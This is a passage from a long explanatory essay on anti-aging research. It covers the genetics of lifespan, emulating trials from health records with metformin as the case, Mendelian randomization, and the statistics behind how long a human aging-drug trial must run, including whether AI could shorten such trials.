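Large samples have also ruled out some claims of large effects. The million-parent study found nothing close to the ten extra years of life that a small study had reported for men with two copies of a shortened growth hormone receptor gene. The earlier claim was plausible because dwarf mice that lack growth hormone live much longer than normal ones. The larger study would probably have detected any variant that was present on more than 5% of gene copies and changed lifespan by at least 0.35 years per copy, so common variants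 that add a decade almost certainly don't exist in the European populations it covered.

The clearest findings on rare variants so far are of ones that shorten life. *Rare genetic associations with human lifespan in UK Biobank are enriched for oncogenic genes* lists BRCA1, BRCA2, ATM and TET2, in which damaging mutations raise the risk of cancer. *German longevity study reveals novel rare pro-longevity alleles clustering in mTOR signaling pathway* (2025) is more hopeful, because it links rare variants in the pathway that rapamycin acts on to longer life. But rare variants need confirmation in other populations more than common ones do, because so few people carry each one.

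### What small effects mean for treatment

Lifespan is polygenic, meaning that many genetic variants influence it, most with very small effects. If a treatment could give everyone the longer-lived version in all twelve regions, and the effects add up, the average person would gain about four years. That would be good for public health but would leave average lifespan far short of 150. Copying the common variants that help people live longer is therefore unlikely to double lifespan.

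High heritability of lifespan doesn't rule out drugs that extend it. Hair colour, which dynomight uses to explain heritability, is strongly genetic, yet dye changes it in an hour. Heritability measures the effects of existing differences under the conditions people already live in. A new drug would change those conditions, so a heritability of 55% doesn't limit its possible effect any more than one of 7% does.

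The size of a natural variant's effect also doesn't limit the size of a drug's effect on the same target. Common variants near the gene for HMG-CoA reductase, the enzyme that statins block, change LDL cholesterol by about 2%, while statins lower it by 30 to 50%. Similarly, common variants of FOXO3, a human counterpart of the roundworm gene *daf-16*, have a barely detectable association with lifespan in studies of hundreds of thousands of people. Yet in 1993, Cynthia Kenyon's team found that strongly disturbing the same pathway in roundworms, with a mutation in the gene *daf-2*, more than doubled their lifespan, provided that *daf-16* was working.

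Evolution gives a reason to expect this. Herskind's team cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's argument that natural selection uses up variation in traits that affect survival and reproduction. A very good version of a gene spreads until everyone has it, and a very bad one disappears. A gene that everyone has in the same form adds nothing to heritability and can't show up in a genome-wide study, even if it controls the pace of aging. None of the twelve regions contains the gene for mTOR itself, the protein that rapamycin blocks, so a company that relied on this list would have missed the single drug that has worked best in mice so far.

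These studies still help researchers choose drug targets, and an inherited variant can be a partial test of a drug that acts on the same protein. They are more useful for finding ways to prevent a single disease than for finding ways to slow aging as a whole.

### What more intelligence could find in the same genomes

Better analysis does extract more from old data. The million-parent team re-examined its regions with a method that looks for several independent variants in each, and found another 335 variants. This raised the share of variation they could explain in new people by 78%, from 0.095% to 0.169%. They also combined their results with 58 earlier studies of risk factors such as cholesterol and body weight, which added seven more regions. AI could do this work quickly and on a much larger scale. It could also help work out which genes the variants affect. Researchers often don't know,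 because most of the variants lie outside genes, and this holds up many such findings.

Separating deaths by cause would also help, if the records existed. If this doubled the share of variation in lifespan due to genes, as Shenhar's team estimates, it would help about as much as doubling the number of people studied.

The remaining limits come from the data. In a sample of a million parents, a common variant has to change lifespan by about 0.22 years per copy to stand out clearly from chance. The required sample grows with the square of the precision, so finding variants worth 0.1 years would take nearly five million parents, however good the analysis. DNA-testing companies and health studies together already hold samples from enough people, but they mostly lack permission to combine them and reliable records of when the parents died. Getting these would take money and negotiation, but would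 not require waiting for a generation to grow old.

How much is left to find depends on which heritability estimate is right. *A Prospective Analysis of Genetic Variants Associated with Human Lifespan*, also by the Calico and Ancestry researchers, estimates that common variants together account for 2 to 8% of the variation in lifespan. If Ruby's 7% is correct, that is nearly all of the genetic influence, and AI would mostly be tracing a small effect to more genes. If the twin studies are correct, most of the genetic influence is still unexplained, and much of it may lie in rare variants or in combinations of genes. AI could contribute far more in that case, because people can't check billions of combinations by hand, though it would still need many carriers of each combination.

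Even complete knowledge of how genes affect lifespan would leave most people's age at death uncertain. If genes explain 25% of the variation, that knowledge would reduce the typical error in predicting a Danish twin's age at death from 16 years to 14. If they explain 55%, the error would still be about 11 years.

For treatment, the more important limit is that genomes show only the changes some people already carry. If no one in the sample has a human equivalent of the *daf-2* mutation, no analysis of the sample can measure its effect. An AI system might suggest trying the mutation based on results in worms and mice, but researchers would still have to test it in cells and animals, and eventually in people.

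## Health records and inherited variants as substitutes for lifespan trials

Health records and inherited variants both shorten the wait for results by using data from years that have already passed. For drugs that people already take, much of that wait is over, because hospitals, insurers and national registers hold decades of prescription and death records. Within weeks, a researcher can compare people who took a drug with people who didn't. Inherited variants allow a different comparison, between people who have had slightly more or less of a particular protein since conception.

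Health records are hard to interpret because doctors and patients chose the treatments. People who took a drug may have been richer, healthier or more careful than people who didn't, and those differences affect how long people live.

### Designing the trial before opening the records

In a target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol for the randomized trial they would have liked to run, then follow it as closely as existing records allow. *Comparative Effectiveness of Metformin Versus Sulfonylureas on Exceptional Longevity in Women* (2025), led by Aladdin Shadyab and Andrea LaCroix, uses this method to compare how likely women with type 2 diabetes are to reach 90 if they start on metformin or on a sulfonylurea, an older type of diabetes drug. The data came from the Women's Health Initiative, which enrolled 161,808 American women in the mid-1990s, according to UC San Diego's *Use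 of Metformin Associated with Exceptional Longevity Among Older Women*.

| Part of the protocol | In a randomized trial | In the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Women of 60 or over with new diabetes and no earlier drug for it | The same, judged from records |
| Treatments | Metformin alone or a sulfonylurea alone | The same |
| Assignment | Chance | The doctor's choice, followed by matching |
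| Time zero | The day of assignment | The day treatment starts |
| Follow-up | Until death or age 90 | The same, as far as records go |
| Outcome | Death before 90 | The same |
| Analysis | By assigned drug, even if a woman later switches | By first drug, even if she later switches |

Researchers use matching to try to make up for the lack of random assignment. A statistical model estimates each woman's chance of getting metformin based on her age, habits, illnesses and other medicines. The researchers then pair women who had the same estimated chance but took different drugs.

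### Immortal time

Researchers can easily choose the wrong time zero, the point from which they start counting deaths. Suppose 1,000 people are diagnosed with diabetes, and 10% of those still alive die each year. After two years, 190 have died. Then 405 of the 810 survivors start a drug that does nothing. A careless researcher sorts all 1,000 people by whether they ever took the drug and counts deaths from the day of diagnosis.

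| Group | People | Deaths in years 1–2 | Deaths in years 3–5 | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 405 | 0 | 110 | 27% |
| Never took it | 595 | 190 | 110 | 50% |

The useless drug appears to cut deaths almost in half. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because everyone who took the drug had to survive the first two years to get it. If the researcher starts counting deaths at two years for both groups, each has 405 people and 110 deaths, and the apparent benefit disappears.

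Medicine has lost a lot of time to this mistake. *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin* (Keys, Hallas and colleagues, 2025) describes early reviews in which diabetics on metformin had 30 to 40% less cancer than those on other drugs. In 2012, Keys's co-author Samy Suissa helped re-examine 24 influential studies of this kind. Thirteen had immortal time bias and nine had a related timing error. Better-designed studies from the same period found no protection against cancer.

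Researchers have nonetheless registered more than 300 trials of metformin as a cancer treatment. The largest published so far gave the drug or a placebo to 3,682 people with breast cancer. After five years the hazard ratio for death was 1.10, so metformin had not improved survival. Quick findings from health records can waste years if they lead researchers to run the wrong trials.

### Diabetics who outlived people without diabetes

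Patient records from British general practices helped make metformin a candidate aging drug. *Can people with type 2 diabetes live longer than people without diabetes?* (Bannister, Holden and colleagues, 2014) compared 78,241 diabetics who started on metformin and 12,222 who started on a sulfonylurea with non-diabetics matched by age, sex and smoking habits. About 14 in 1,000 metformin patients died each year, compared with 15 in 1,000 of their controls. Among sulfonylurea patients the rate was 51 in 1,000, compared with 29 for their controls. After adjustment for other illnesses and medicines, median survival time was 15% shorter for non-diabetics than for diabetics on metformin.

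The result was surprising because diabetes at 50 normally shortens life by about six years. The metformin patients were also heavier than their controls and had more heart disease. Bannister's team suggested that metformin might benefit people without diabetes. A planned trial in older people is meant to test this idea.

The study avoided the simplest kind of immortal time bias by requiring controls as well as patients to survive the first 180 days. Keys and colleagues find two other problems. First, patients left the study 90 days after a change of treatment. People whose diabetes got worse usually needed a second drug, so the metformin group increasingly consisted of people who were doing well. Second, each control left on the same date as the matching patient, regardless of the control's own health.

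The study also chose as controls people who never developed diabetes, which researchers can know only from each person's later records. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 healthy people die within five years and another 100 develop diabetes. Leaving out those who develop diabetes raises the share who died from 10% to 11%, though nobody's health has changed. The error is small here, but it grows when the condition is more common or the follow-up is longer.

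Keys had already led a reanalysis of the question using Danish national registers from 1996 to 2012. In *Reassessing the evidence of a survival advantage in Type 2 diabetes* (2022), diabetics who started on metformin died at 1.52 times the rate of people without diabetes. Among twin pairs in which only one twin had diabetes, the ratio was 1.90. Adjusting for other illnesses and social differences lowered these ratios to 1.32 and 1.64. No version of the analysis showed diabetics living as long as people without diabetes.

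Welsh records show a similar result over a longer period. *Comparison of long-term effects of metformin on longevity* (Stevenson-Hoare, Leonenko and Escott-Price, 2023) followed patients for up to 20 years. Those taking metformin had a death rate 69% higher than matched controls, although one analysis found a survival advantage in the first year. The British patients, by comparison, were followed for an average of only 2.8 years, which is short for a claim about aging.

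Keys's team never found out why the Danish and British results differ. Death rates were the same in both countries for sulfonylurea patients and for both sets of controls, but the British metformin patients died at a 43% lower rate than the Danish ones. The team couldn't reproduce the gap by varying its methods, so the design flaws probably explain only part of it.

Neither study emulates a trial that anyone could run, because nobody can randomly assign people to have diabetes and take metformin. The comparison mixes the harm of the disease with any benefit of the drug, so the higher death rate in Denmark could occur even if the drug helps somewhat.

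### Survival to age 90

A trial could address the question about women reaching 90. Only 438 of the 161,808 women met the conditions and had a match. Each year, 3.7 in 100 of those who started on metformin died before reaching 90, compared with 5.0 in 100 of those who started on a sulfonylurea. The hazard ratio was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.88). *Causal inference in medical records and complementary systems pharmacology* reported a larger difference between the two drugs in American hospital records, with a hazard ratio of 0.57.

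People on metformin may outlive people on sulfonylureas because metformin lengthens life, because sulfonylureas shorten it, or because doctors give metformin to healthier people. There is good reason to suspect the doctors' choices matter, since they avoid metformin in patients with weak kidneys, and in Bannister's data the sulfonylurea patients were nearly seven years older and had worse kidney function. Shadyab's team matched women on heart disease, lung disease, cancer, weight and several other factors, but the paper's abstract does not list kidney function among them.

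Randomized trials make it less likely that either sulfonylureas or metformin has a large effect on survival. CAROLINA, a trial published in 2019, compared the sulfonylurea glimepiride with linagliptin, a newer drug that neither raises nor lowers the risk of heart disease. About 6,000 diabetics took one of the two drugs for six years, and both groups had almost the same number of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. For metformin, the best long test is the US Diabetes Prevention Program, which gave the drug or a placebo to people with prediabetes (blood sugar that is high but below the threshold for diabetes). After about 21 years, the hazard ratio for death was 0.99, meaning the death rate was almost the same in both groups.

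If neither drug changes death rates much, most of the 30% gap must come from differences between the patients. The argument isn't conclusive, because the Prevention Program's participants weren't diabetic when they joined, and people in the placebo group later took metformin for an average of 2.3 years, compared with 10.7 in the metformin group. Those two groups also had only about 300 deaths, too few to rule out a benefit of up to 20%. But a benefit of 43%, as in the American hospital records, would almost certainly have shown up.

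Results from the same program in 2026 were mixed. NIH's *For adults with prediabetes, lifestyle intervention lowered risk* (2026) reports on 1,173 participants whose insurance claims the researchers could follow. By the end, 85% of the metformin group had at least two chronic diseases, compared with 87% of the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Diet and exercise reduced that risk by 21%. *Metformin and Dementia Risk* (Aiken, 2026) describes a 22-year follow-up that links metformin to less dementia and better memory. This deserves attention because dementia is common in old age, but tests at 12 years had found no effect on thinking or memory, and a trial that examines many outcomes will find some apparent benefits by chance.

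### How often emulations match trials

One confounded drug comparison doesn't condemn the method. The best way to judge it is to emulate trials whose results are known. The RCT-DUPLICATE project did this for 32 drug trials with three American insurance databases, as Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, report. After seeing the results, the team separated the trials whose design the insurance data could reproduce closely from the rest. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, later collected 106 comparisons from 49 studies. (The two Wangs are different people.)

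| Emulations | Number | Correlation with the trials' results |
|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close | 16 | 0.93 |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, loose | 16 | 0.53 |
| Later review, all | 106 | 0.58 |
| Later review, close | 62 | 0.83 |

The best case in Scannell and Bosley's table was a laboratory model with a correlation of 0.5, and a close emulation does far better. But the comparison makes health records look better than they are, because the drugs had already been through laboratory testing and early trials. *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials* also reports that the project chose trials that looked feasible to emulate from insurance claims.

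A study's design matters more than its data. One emulation in the later review used a Swedish register to study when patients with failing kidneys should start dialysis, and found hazard ratios of 0.96 to 0.97, in line with the trial. Conventional analyses that made timing errors had reversed the result.

Averages and correlations can hide large errors in single cases. In 41% of the 106 comparisons, the emulation's estimate differed from the trial's by 20% or more. The two agreed in only half of the comparisons on whether there was a statistically significant effect. Some of this disagreement comes from chance in the trials themselves, but errors of this size could easily hide the effect of an aging drug that lowered death rates by 10%.

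Emulations agreed less well with trials when the treatment took time to work, perhaps because patients in ordinary care stop taking their drugs sooner than trial participants do. Only eight of the 106 comparisons involved such a delay, so the evidence is limited, but almost any aging drug would also take time to work.

Every emulation in the review also came after the trial it copied, so the researchers could have known the trial's result before they began. The review cites an older analysis of 16 studies that used routine health data and were published before the corresponding trials. On average, those studies overstated the survival benefit by 31%. An error of that size would make a drug with no effect on survival appear to prevent about a quarter of deaths. Few of the older studies used the careful designs described here, and a test of modern designs before the trial results are known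 would be much more informative.

### Which aging drugs have records

Health records can replace a trial, or at least show whether one is worth running, when many people have taken the drug for years and a similar drug exists for comparison. Acarbose and canagliflozin, which both lengthened the lives of mice, meet these conditions because people with diabetes take them. Rapamycin is harder to study this way because most of its long-term users have had an organ transplant, which affects survival far more than any aging drug is likely to. Even metformin has few good records in people without diabetes. *Evaluation of metformin for epilepsy prevention or seizure control* compared metformin users without diabetes with users of weight-loss treatments and found a hazard ratio for death of 1.04, but the confidence interval, 0.59 to 1.82, includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

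Health records are better for ruling out large effects than for finding small ones. The yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years of age, so a drug that halved it at every age would add roughly eight years of life. That effect would be visible even if the estimated risk were off by 20 or 30%. If a common medicine had such an effect, somebody would probably have noticed by now, so drugs already in pharmacies are very unlikely to double the human lifespan.

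A new drug has no health records to study. If an aging drug reached the market in 2035, nobody outside its trials would have ten years of use on record before 2045.

### Inheritance as a lottery

A parent carries two copies of most genes and passes on one of them by chance. Mendelian randomization treats this as a lottery that took place at conception, before income, habits or illness could influence the draw. It uses inherited variants to estimate the effect of a biological factor, such as cholesterol, on an outcome, such as heart disease. The method needs three assumptions:

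- The variant changes the factor.
- Nothing else influences both who carries the variant and who gets the outcome. Ancestry can break this assumption, if a variant is more common in a population that also eats differently.
- The variant affects the outcome only by way of the factor.

Researchers can check the first assumption by measuring the factor, and can partly check the second by comparing siblings. The third is the hardest to verify. For example, the harmful version of APOE raises LDL cholesterol and also causes dementia through other mechanisms. Anyone who used that variant to estimate cholesterol's effect on lifespan would blame cholesterol for deaths from dementia.

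If the assumptions hold, the estimate is a simple ratio:

effect of the factor on the outcome = variant's effect on the outcome ÷ variant's effect on the factor

The best-known success concerns PCSK9, a protein that destroys the receptors the liver uses to remove LDL cholesterol from the blood. In 2010, Marianne Benn and colleagues in Copenhagen pooled data on 66,698 people. Carriers of a variant that weakens PCSK9 had 0.43 mmol/L less LDL cholesterol than other people and 28% less heart disease. If each mmol/L reduces risk by the same proportion, this corresponds to 53% less heart disease per mmol/L of LDL cholesterol (0.72^(1/0.43) ≈ 0.47).

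French researchers linked PCSK9 to cholesterol in 2003, in families with dangerously high levels, and regulators approved the first drugs against it in 2015. A trial of one of them in 27,564 patients, published in 2017, found 15% fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events after about two years, so the genetic evidence had pointed to the right target. But the review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls PCSK9 an outlier, and even in this fast case, approval came twelve years after the genetic discovery.

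### The failure of HDL cholesterol

The method has also shown that HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, probably does not itself protect the heart. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks, and several companies spent years developing drugs to raise it. In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant that raises HDL but does not change other blood fats. If HDL were protective, carriers should have had 13% fewer heart attacks. In data on some 116,000 people, they had about as many as everyone else.

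A few months later, Eli Lilly began testing evacetrapib, a drug that more than doubles HDL cholesterol, in 12,092 patients. The company stopped the trial in 2015 because the drug wasn't preventing heart attacks or strokes. Two other drugs that raise HDL had already failed in large trials, and patients on one of them, torcetrapib, had died at a higher rate than the controls.

The genetic study used existing blood samples, while the evacetrapib trial took three years and thousands of volunteers. Mendelian randomization can save that kind of time. A similar study could test an aging clock that people hope to use as a surrogate endpoint. If variants that lower the clock's reading have no effect on lifespan, then lowering it with a drug probably won't extend life, just as raising HDL with evacetrapib didn't prevent heart attacks.

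### Drug targets and length of life

Several teams have used the parental lifespan data from searches for longevity variants to estimate how particular traits affect lifespan. Peter Joshi and colleagues estimated in 2017 that each extra unit of body mass index shortens life by about seven months. In 2021, Iyas Daghlas and Dipender Gill estimated that lowering LDL cholesterol by about 1 mmol/L from birth adds roughly a year. That small gain is reason for caution, because LDL cholesterol is one of the best drug targets in medicine. Lifelong lower LDL raises life expectancy by little more than 1% because people who avoid heart disease still die of other things.

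Other results are closer to aging itself. In 2020, Paul Timmers and colleagues combined genetic data on healthspan, parental lifespan and survival to very old age, and found signs that high levels of iron in the blood shorten life. In 2023, Shan Luo and colleagues studied genes for proteins through which metformin may work. Variants that lower blood sugar in two of these genes were linked to a lower biological age on a clock calculated from blood tests. This is mild support for metformin, but the clock may partly reflect blood sugar, so the result isn't evidence of longer life.

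Variants can also help explain why patients on sulfonylureas die sooner, a question that health records leave open. If the drugs harm the heart, people born with a variant that imitates them should have more heart disease. Connor Emdin and colleagues tested one such variant in 2017 and found that carriers had slightly less. The drugs are therefore unlikely to cause the earlier deaths, which again suggests that the kind of patient who gets them explains the difference.

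### Genetic support and a drug's chance of approval

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how much human genetics helps across drug development. They collected 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease and checked whether variants in the target's gene were linked to the same disease or a very similar one. Drugs with this genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to market as drugs without it, and 3.7 times as likely when the evidence came from a disease caused by a single gene. Variants with small effects predicted success as well as variants with large ones, which fits the example of statins, where variants near the target gene have weak effects.

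Only about 5% of the projects now in clinical trials have genetic support. If the average chance of approval is 6.7%, as in Norstella's data, the chance is about 16% with genetic support and 6% without it. A company would then need 14 supported candidates for a 90% chance of at least one approval, compared with 34 candidates that each have the average chance. Most of the benefit of genetic support comes in Phases II and III, where failure wastes the most time.

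The 2.6 figure may overstate what a company can expect. In most cases the genetic evidence appeared after the company had chosen its target, and a drug's success prompts further study of the same gene. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that older genetic evidence did predict later approvals for single-gene diseases. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that trials that ended early were less likely to have genetic support.

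Genetics is also more useful for choosing between drug candidates than for finding new ones. Recent studies raised the number of genes associated with type 2 diabetes from 217 to 862. Two of the 645 newly associated genes are targets of drugs already on the market.

No such figure exists for aging, because no drug has been approved for it. Past projects have also been slow. Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 13 years from a genetic discovery to the first human trial of a drug based on it, and 21 years from discovery to approval. AI could greatly shorten the first 13 years, but the eight years of human trials and review would remain.

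### Variants act for life

An inherited variant acts from conception, while people would probably start taking an aging drug in middle age or later. For each mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol, the variant in PCSK9 implies 53% less heart disease, whereas statin trials find about 22% fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events after about five years of treatment. Cholesterol builds up in arteries over decades, so starting early helps more. Using the genetic figure to predict the effect of treatment begun at 70 would therefore give more than twice the benefit patients actually get.

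For most targets, nobody knows how much the effect of an inherited variant differs from that of a drug started late in life, or which is larger. A variant might lengthen life only because it slows growth in childhood, as a lack of growth hormone does in mice, in which case a drug given to someone old would do nothing. A drug might also work in old age where a variant doesn't, if the body has adapted to the variant since birth.

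The usual ratio also assumes that effects scale proportionally. If a variant lowers a protein's activity by 5% and adds two months of life, the ratio predicts more than three years from a drug that blocks the protein completely. But the body may need some minimum level of the protein's activity, and data from carriers of the variant can't show what that minimum is.

Neither health records nor inherited variants can test new mechanisms, such as the cell reprogramming that Retro works on. No known family inherits a gene that switches the reprogramming proteins on for a few days in late life and then off again, and no one has yet taken such a treatment for years. Only trials can test these treatments, which are the strongest candidates for very large gains in lifespan.

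### What AI can and can't recover

AI can make both methods much faster. Writing a protocol, translating it into database codes, running the analysis and checking for timing errors takes a team months. Software agents could do this in days for thousands of drugs, and could check each analysis for immortal time bias, an error epidemiologists have made repeatedly. AI can also link hospital notes, prescriptions, scans and death registers, if the owners of the data agree. Wang and colleagues found that emulations agreed with trials better when they used linked data than when they used insurance claims or electronic records alone.

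However, running more analyses produces more false leads, just as running more trials does. Among 1,000 useless drugs, about 25 would look beneficial by chance. Hidden differences between patients would make other useless drugs look beneficial, and larger samples would make those false leads more convincing.

A large sample does little to correct for differences between the groups being compared, as a study of weight-loss drugs shows. *GLP-1 users saw lower risks of heart attack and stroke* (Gray, 2026) reports on the records of 256,492 adults with obesity and prediabetes. Those who took drugs such as semaglutide were 41% less likely to die than those who took metformin, a gap that surprised the study's lead author. In a randomized trial of semaglutide in people with heart disease, the reduction in risk of death compared with placebo was 19%. The patients and the comparison differ, so both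 figures could be right. But the new drugs are expensive, and people who can get them tend to have more money and better insurance, which also lengthen life.

Adjustment works only for differences that show up in the data, at least indirectly. Suppose metformin does nothing. Over some period, 20% of frail patients and 5% of robust ones die, but nobody recorded who was frail. Doctors, who can see frailty, give metformin to a group that is 20% frail and a sulfonylurea to a group that is 40% frail. Then 8% of the metformin patients and 11% of the others die, so metformin appears to prevent 27% of deaths, close to the figure for women reaching 90.

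If instead both groups were equally frail and metformin really did prevent 27% of deaths, the records would be the same, with 8% dead in one group and 11% in the other. No analyst, however intelligent, could distinguish the two situations using only those records, because they don't contain the necessary information. Adding patients would only make the 27% estimate more precise.

Still, most things about a patient leave some trace. Frailty shows up in doctors' notes, missed appointments and hospital video of how a person walks, and AI can read all of these on a scale that people can't. Researchers can also check for hidden differences between groups by looking at an outcome the drug could not plausibly affect. If metformin patients were also less likely to die in plane crashes or to need their wisdom teeth out, they must have differed from the comparison group to begin with.

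A better approach is to study cases where something close to chance decided who got a treatment. Wales offered a shingles vaccine to people born on or after 2 September 1933 and refused it to anyone older. People born a week apart hardly differ in other ways, and in 2025 Markus Eyting, Pascal Geldsetzer and colleagues used the cut-off to estimate that the vaccine prevented about a fifth of dementia diagnoses over seven years. An AI system could search the world's health rules, drug shortages and insurance changes for thousands of similar cases. This might be the most valuable thing AI could do with existing records, though it only works for treatments that many people have already had.

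A language model has probably been trained on the results of most published trials, so it could reproduce them without having learned anything from the health records. Trials still in progress are therefore a fairer test of an AI system's emulations. Two of them, VA-IMPACT and MIMET, are testing metformin in people with prediabetes and heart disease and should finish between 2028 and 2030. Those who believe AI can replace such trials could publish its predictions for both now.

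## How long a human trial of an aging drug has to run

A trial that measures survival can't end until enough participants have died to tell the drug's effect from chance. For a trial that splits people equally between a drug and a placebo, statisticians calculate the number like this:

deaths needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the death rate in the treated group divided by that in the control group, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false result from a useless drug to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. Everything before the division sign equals 31.36.

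The number of participants doesn't appear in the formula. It affects only how quickly the deaths accumulate.

### Counting deaths among 10,000 people

Suppose 10,000 people aged 70 join a trial on the same day, and half of them get the drug. In the control group, the yearly death rate starts at 2% and rises by 9% a year, so it doubles about every eight years. After t years, each control has faced a cumulative risk of

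H = 0.02 × (1.09^t − 1) ÷ ln 1.09

and a share 1 − e^(−H) of the group has died. If the drug lowers the death rate by a constant proportion, H in the treated group is multiplied by the hazard ratio.

A drug that cuts the death rate by 10% has a hazard ratio of 0.9. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is −0.105, and its square is 0.0111, so the trial needs 31.36 ÷ 0.0111, or about 2,825 deaths. About 200 people across the two groups die in the first year, 1,120 by the end of the fifth and 2,600 by the end of the tenth. The trial reaches the required number of deaths after 10.7 years.

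If the drug halves the death rate from the first day, the squared logarithm of the ratio of death rates is 0.48 and the trial needs about 65 deaths. The controls die at a rate of 100 a year and the treated patients at 50, so the trial reaches 65 deaths in about five months.

A drug might instead slow aging from the day treatment starts. Suppose the death rate among treated patients also starts at 2% but rises by 4.5% a year instead of 9%. The groups separate slowly, and after one year 103 controls and 101 treated patients have died. The logarithm of the hazard ratio falls by about 0.042 for each year of treatment, so its average over all the deaths is used in the formula. In a trial of six and a half years, the average death comes 3.4 years after the start, when the logarithm is −0.144. With that value, the formula gives a requirement of about 1,510 deaths, which is how many occur in the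 six and a half years. A statistical test that gives more weight to late deaths would shorten the trial to about six years.

The table also includes a drug that stops the death rate from rising at all, so that people of 90 die at the same rate as people of 70. The last column is for the case where each drug keeps working for life.

| Effect of the drug | Deaths needed with 10,000 people | Time with 10,000 people | Time with 100,000 people | Average gain in life from age 70 |
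|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate 10% lower | 2,825 | 10.7 years | 1.4 years | 10 months |
| Death rate halved at once | 65 | 5 months | 2 weeks | 6 years |
| Yearly rise in death rate halved | 1,510 | 6.5 years | 3.2 years | 6 years |
| Yearly rise in death rate stopped | 900 | 4.3 years | 2 years | 34 years |

Halving the death rate would give an average 70-year-old about six extra years of life. Halving the rate's yearly rise would give about the same, but it would take about 15 times as long to prove because the benefit appears more slowly. Even a drug that stopped the rise completely, so that the average participant lived to 120, would need a trial of more than four years.

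Adding participants helps least with the two drugs that act on the yearly rise. With ten times as many people, the wait falls by a factor of more than seven for the 10% drug but only by half for these two, because a shorter trial also gives the groups less time to separate.

### The one-year trial

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. The time needed to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for outcomes is largely the same no matter how confident everyone is in the drug.

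The formula supports Teslo's point about confidence. Even if an AI system were certain that a drug cut the death rate by 10%, a trial would still need 2,825 deaths to demonstrate it. But Amodei's argument is mainly about large effects, and the formula supports him there. The drug that halves the death rate at once would need only about 142 deaths, which takes 11 months, to pass a much stricter test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

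Teslo concedes in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but doesn't regard this as a general solution. In aging trials, whether early stopping helps depends on what the drug does. If a treatment gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 54-year-olds, the benefit would be clear within weeks of full enrolment. If a treatment only slowed further aging, the trial would take years, even if the treatment worked perfectly. Amodei's one-year trial is therefore plausible for drugs that reverse aging but not for drugs that slow it. Most of the drugs that lengthen the lives of mice are thought to slow aging, while cell reprogramming is an attempt to reverse it.

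Recruitment slows even the fast case. If the 10,000 people join steadily over two years, the trial of the drug that halves the death rate reaches 65 deaths about 16 months after the first person enrols, rather than five. Teslo expects AI to help match patients to trials, choose sites and draft submissions, but this would save little time without regulatory reform. A drug must also still go through earlier phases and regulatory review. Cutting Phase III from the usual 3.3 years to one would shorten the typical 10.5 years of clinical development to 8.2.

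### Trials as a source of data

Large late trials mostly confirm whether a drug works. Teslo points out that small early trials are run to learn how a drug behaves in the body and how the disease responds. Today's AI systems for drug discovery are trained mainly on data from cells and animals. To predict results in people almost perfectly, they would need far more data from people, and those data come from the trials that better AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

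A reader's reply published by Asimov Press makes the best case that AI could shorten these trials. It argues that an AI system as capable as the best researchers would need no more data than they do, and might invent accurate simulations or lab-grown organs to test drugs on. If the system's predictions held true in people 99% of the time, trials might take only a couple of years. If every patient were healthy by every available measure after a few months, few people would insist on 15 years of follow-up.

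The last point is right for a drug that restores lost function. If 70-year-olds could soon run like 40-year-olds, nobody would need to count deaths to see that the drug mattered. The 99% figure is harder to accept because someone would have to demonstrate that accuracy. An AI system would need about 300 correct predictions in a row, each checked in people, to show with 95% confidence that it was right at least 99% of the time (0.99^299 is just under 5%). The checks could include drugs for other diseases, some with quick outcomes, but a perfect record on infections and cancers would be weak evidence of accuracy on aging, where no success has yet been confirmed in people.

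### Good drugs and slow trials in osteoporosis

Teslo uses osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women, as an example of what happens when drug candidates are good but trials are slow. The animal model is unusually reliable. When researchers remove a rat's ovaries, it loses bone much as women do after menopause, and drugs that help the rat usually help women too. About 84% of osteoporosis drugs that enter Phase III succeed, compared with 58% of all drugs at that stage.

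Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Phase III trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because regulators want evidence of fewer fractures and fractures are uncommon. The formula for deaths also works for fractures. If a new drug prevents 20% of the fractures that occur on existing treatment, the trial needs about 630 fractures. A trial of 10,000 patients would take almost five years to record that many if 1.5% of the comparison group break a bone each year.

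This is good evidence that better prediction doesn't by itself make trials quick or attract investors. It is less certain that trial costs explain most of the lack of investment, because osteoporosis already has cheap, effective drugs, so a new one has less room to improve on them and would make less money. An aging drug would have no such rivals, so it could justify a more expensive trial.

Trials of osteoporosis drugs would be much smaller if they could measure bone density instead of fractures. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get the FDA to accept bone density as a substitute. Companies held the trial data separately, nobody had much incentive to pay for a measure that all their competitors could use, and the regulatory process was long and opaque. These problems, rather than the science, held the effort up. AI could have analysed the data in an afternoon, but only after someone had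 persuaded the companies to share them.

### TAME and the missing $50 million

The best-known plan for a human trial of an aging drug is TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin). According to the American Federation for Aging Research's *The TAME Trial*, it would last six years and enrol more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 research institutions. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, a 2026 review, adds that the participants would not have diabetes.

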